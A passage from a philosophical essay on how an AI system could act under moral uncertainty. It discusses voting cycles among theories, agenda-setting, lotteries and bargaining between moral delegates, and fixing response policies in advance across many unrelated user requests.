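Separate votes can also contradict one another when there are three theories. In Newberry and Ord's cycle among three theories with equal credence, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Suppose X, Y and Z are standing policies and the system reviews them two at a time. Starting from X, it switches to Z, then to Y, then back to X. If each switch is slightly harmful according to all three theories, the outcome is worse by all three than if the system had never voted.

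A designer can stop the cycle by holding only two votes, but then their order determines the winner. If the first vote is between X and Y, Z wins the second. If the first is between Y and Z, X wins the second, and if it is between Z and X, Y does. Whoever sets the agenda can therefore pick any of the three policies, even though the credences are equal and every vote is fair.

### A system that keeps no record of concessions

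Trades are hardest for a system that answers unrelated requests from many people and keeps no record of past concessions. The delegate for honesty has no reason to give way on the misleading message if the system won't remember to favor it in a later decision. Copies of the system may also be answering thousands of other people at the same time, with no way to agree on which delegates should give way in return.

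Lotteries work badly here too. If the assistant has a 60% chance of writing the false witness statement each time it is asked, a user who asks five times has a 99% chance of getting it. A later refusal doesn't undo an earlier answer, so repeated lotteries favour whichever theory supports what the user wants.

One reply is to bundle decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that a person's options are the plans she is able to decide on now, a view they call decisionism. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions together, so she should. No human can decide on a complete plan for life, so the bundle stays manageable. Kaczmarek and colleagues are only cautiously optimistic about this, partly because they leave open what it takes to be able to decide on something. For an AI system, the size of the bundle also depends on who is deciding. A deployed model that handles one conversation can't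 make commitments for other conversations, so its bundle is a single request. Its developer can shape how it responds to every request and so faces a much larger decision.

This suggests fixing a policy in advance. Before deployment, the delegates could bargain over whole kinds of request and agree, for example, that the system will help people hide from violent partners but never fabricate evidence. The system would then need no record of concessions, because each answer would already follow the deal. It would also answer repeated requests in the same way, so users would gain nothing by asking again. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* fixes a policy in advance on a small scale, though without bargaining between theories. In its main example, a diabetic called Hal has lost his insulin and can either wait two hours for a delivery or steal some from a neighbour. Waiting carries a 60% risk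 of death each hour, or 84% in total, so a program that looked only one hour ahead would underestimate the risk. The paper's program instead chooses a policy for both hours at the start. It considers only policies without randomness, because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions.

A policy fixed in advance depends on a forecast of what people will ask. If the two requests in the example are equally common, both theories do better under the deal than under separate lotteries. This holds as long as requests for the misleading message make up about 13% to 94% of the total. Above 94%, the deal goes against the honesty theory so often, and favours it so rarely, that the theory would do better under the lotteries. The developer's sample of requests is therefore another input that can favour one theory, and she would have to renegotiate the policy if the requests changed.

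Credences can also change. Suppose the honesty theory's delegate gives way today in return for a concession next year, and by then the designer has only 1% credence in the honesty theory. If she keeps the bargain, she acts on a theory she hardly believes, but if she breaks it, delegates have little reason to accept future promises. Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* treats contracts about the future and changes in credence as part of its theory. The delegates could agree beforehand on what happens if the credences change, but this would make the negotiation even more complicated.

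The remaining reply is to accept some inconsistency. Newberry and Ord think intransitive verdicts are almost unavoidable if a method is to avoid fanaticism, and bundling decisions reduces the damage without requiring a single negotiation over all of them. For an assistant that mostly answers unrelated questions, a cycle may rarely matter, because the same three options seldom come up in successive pairs. Missed trades probably do more harm, since they can happen whenever two theories disagree about requests with different stakes. A developer could therefore run the bargaining in advance for the kinds of request where the theories conflict most, and tolerate some inconsistency in the rest.
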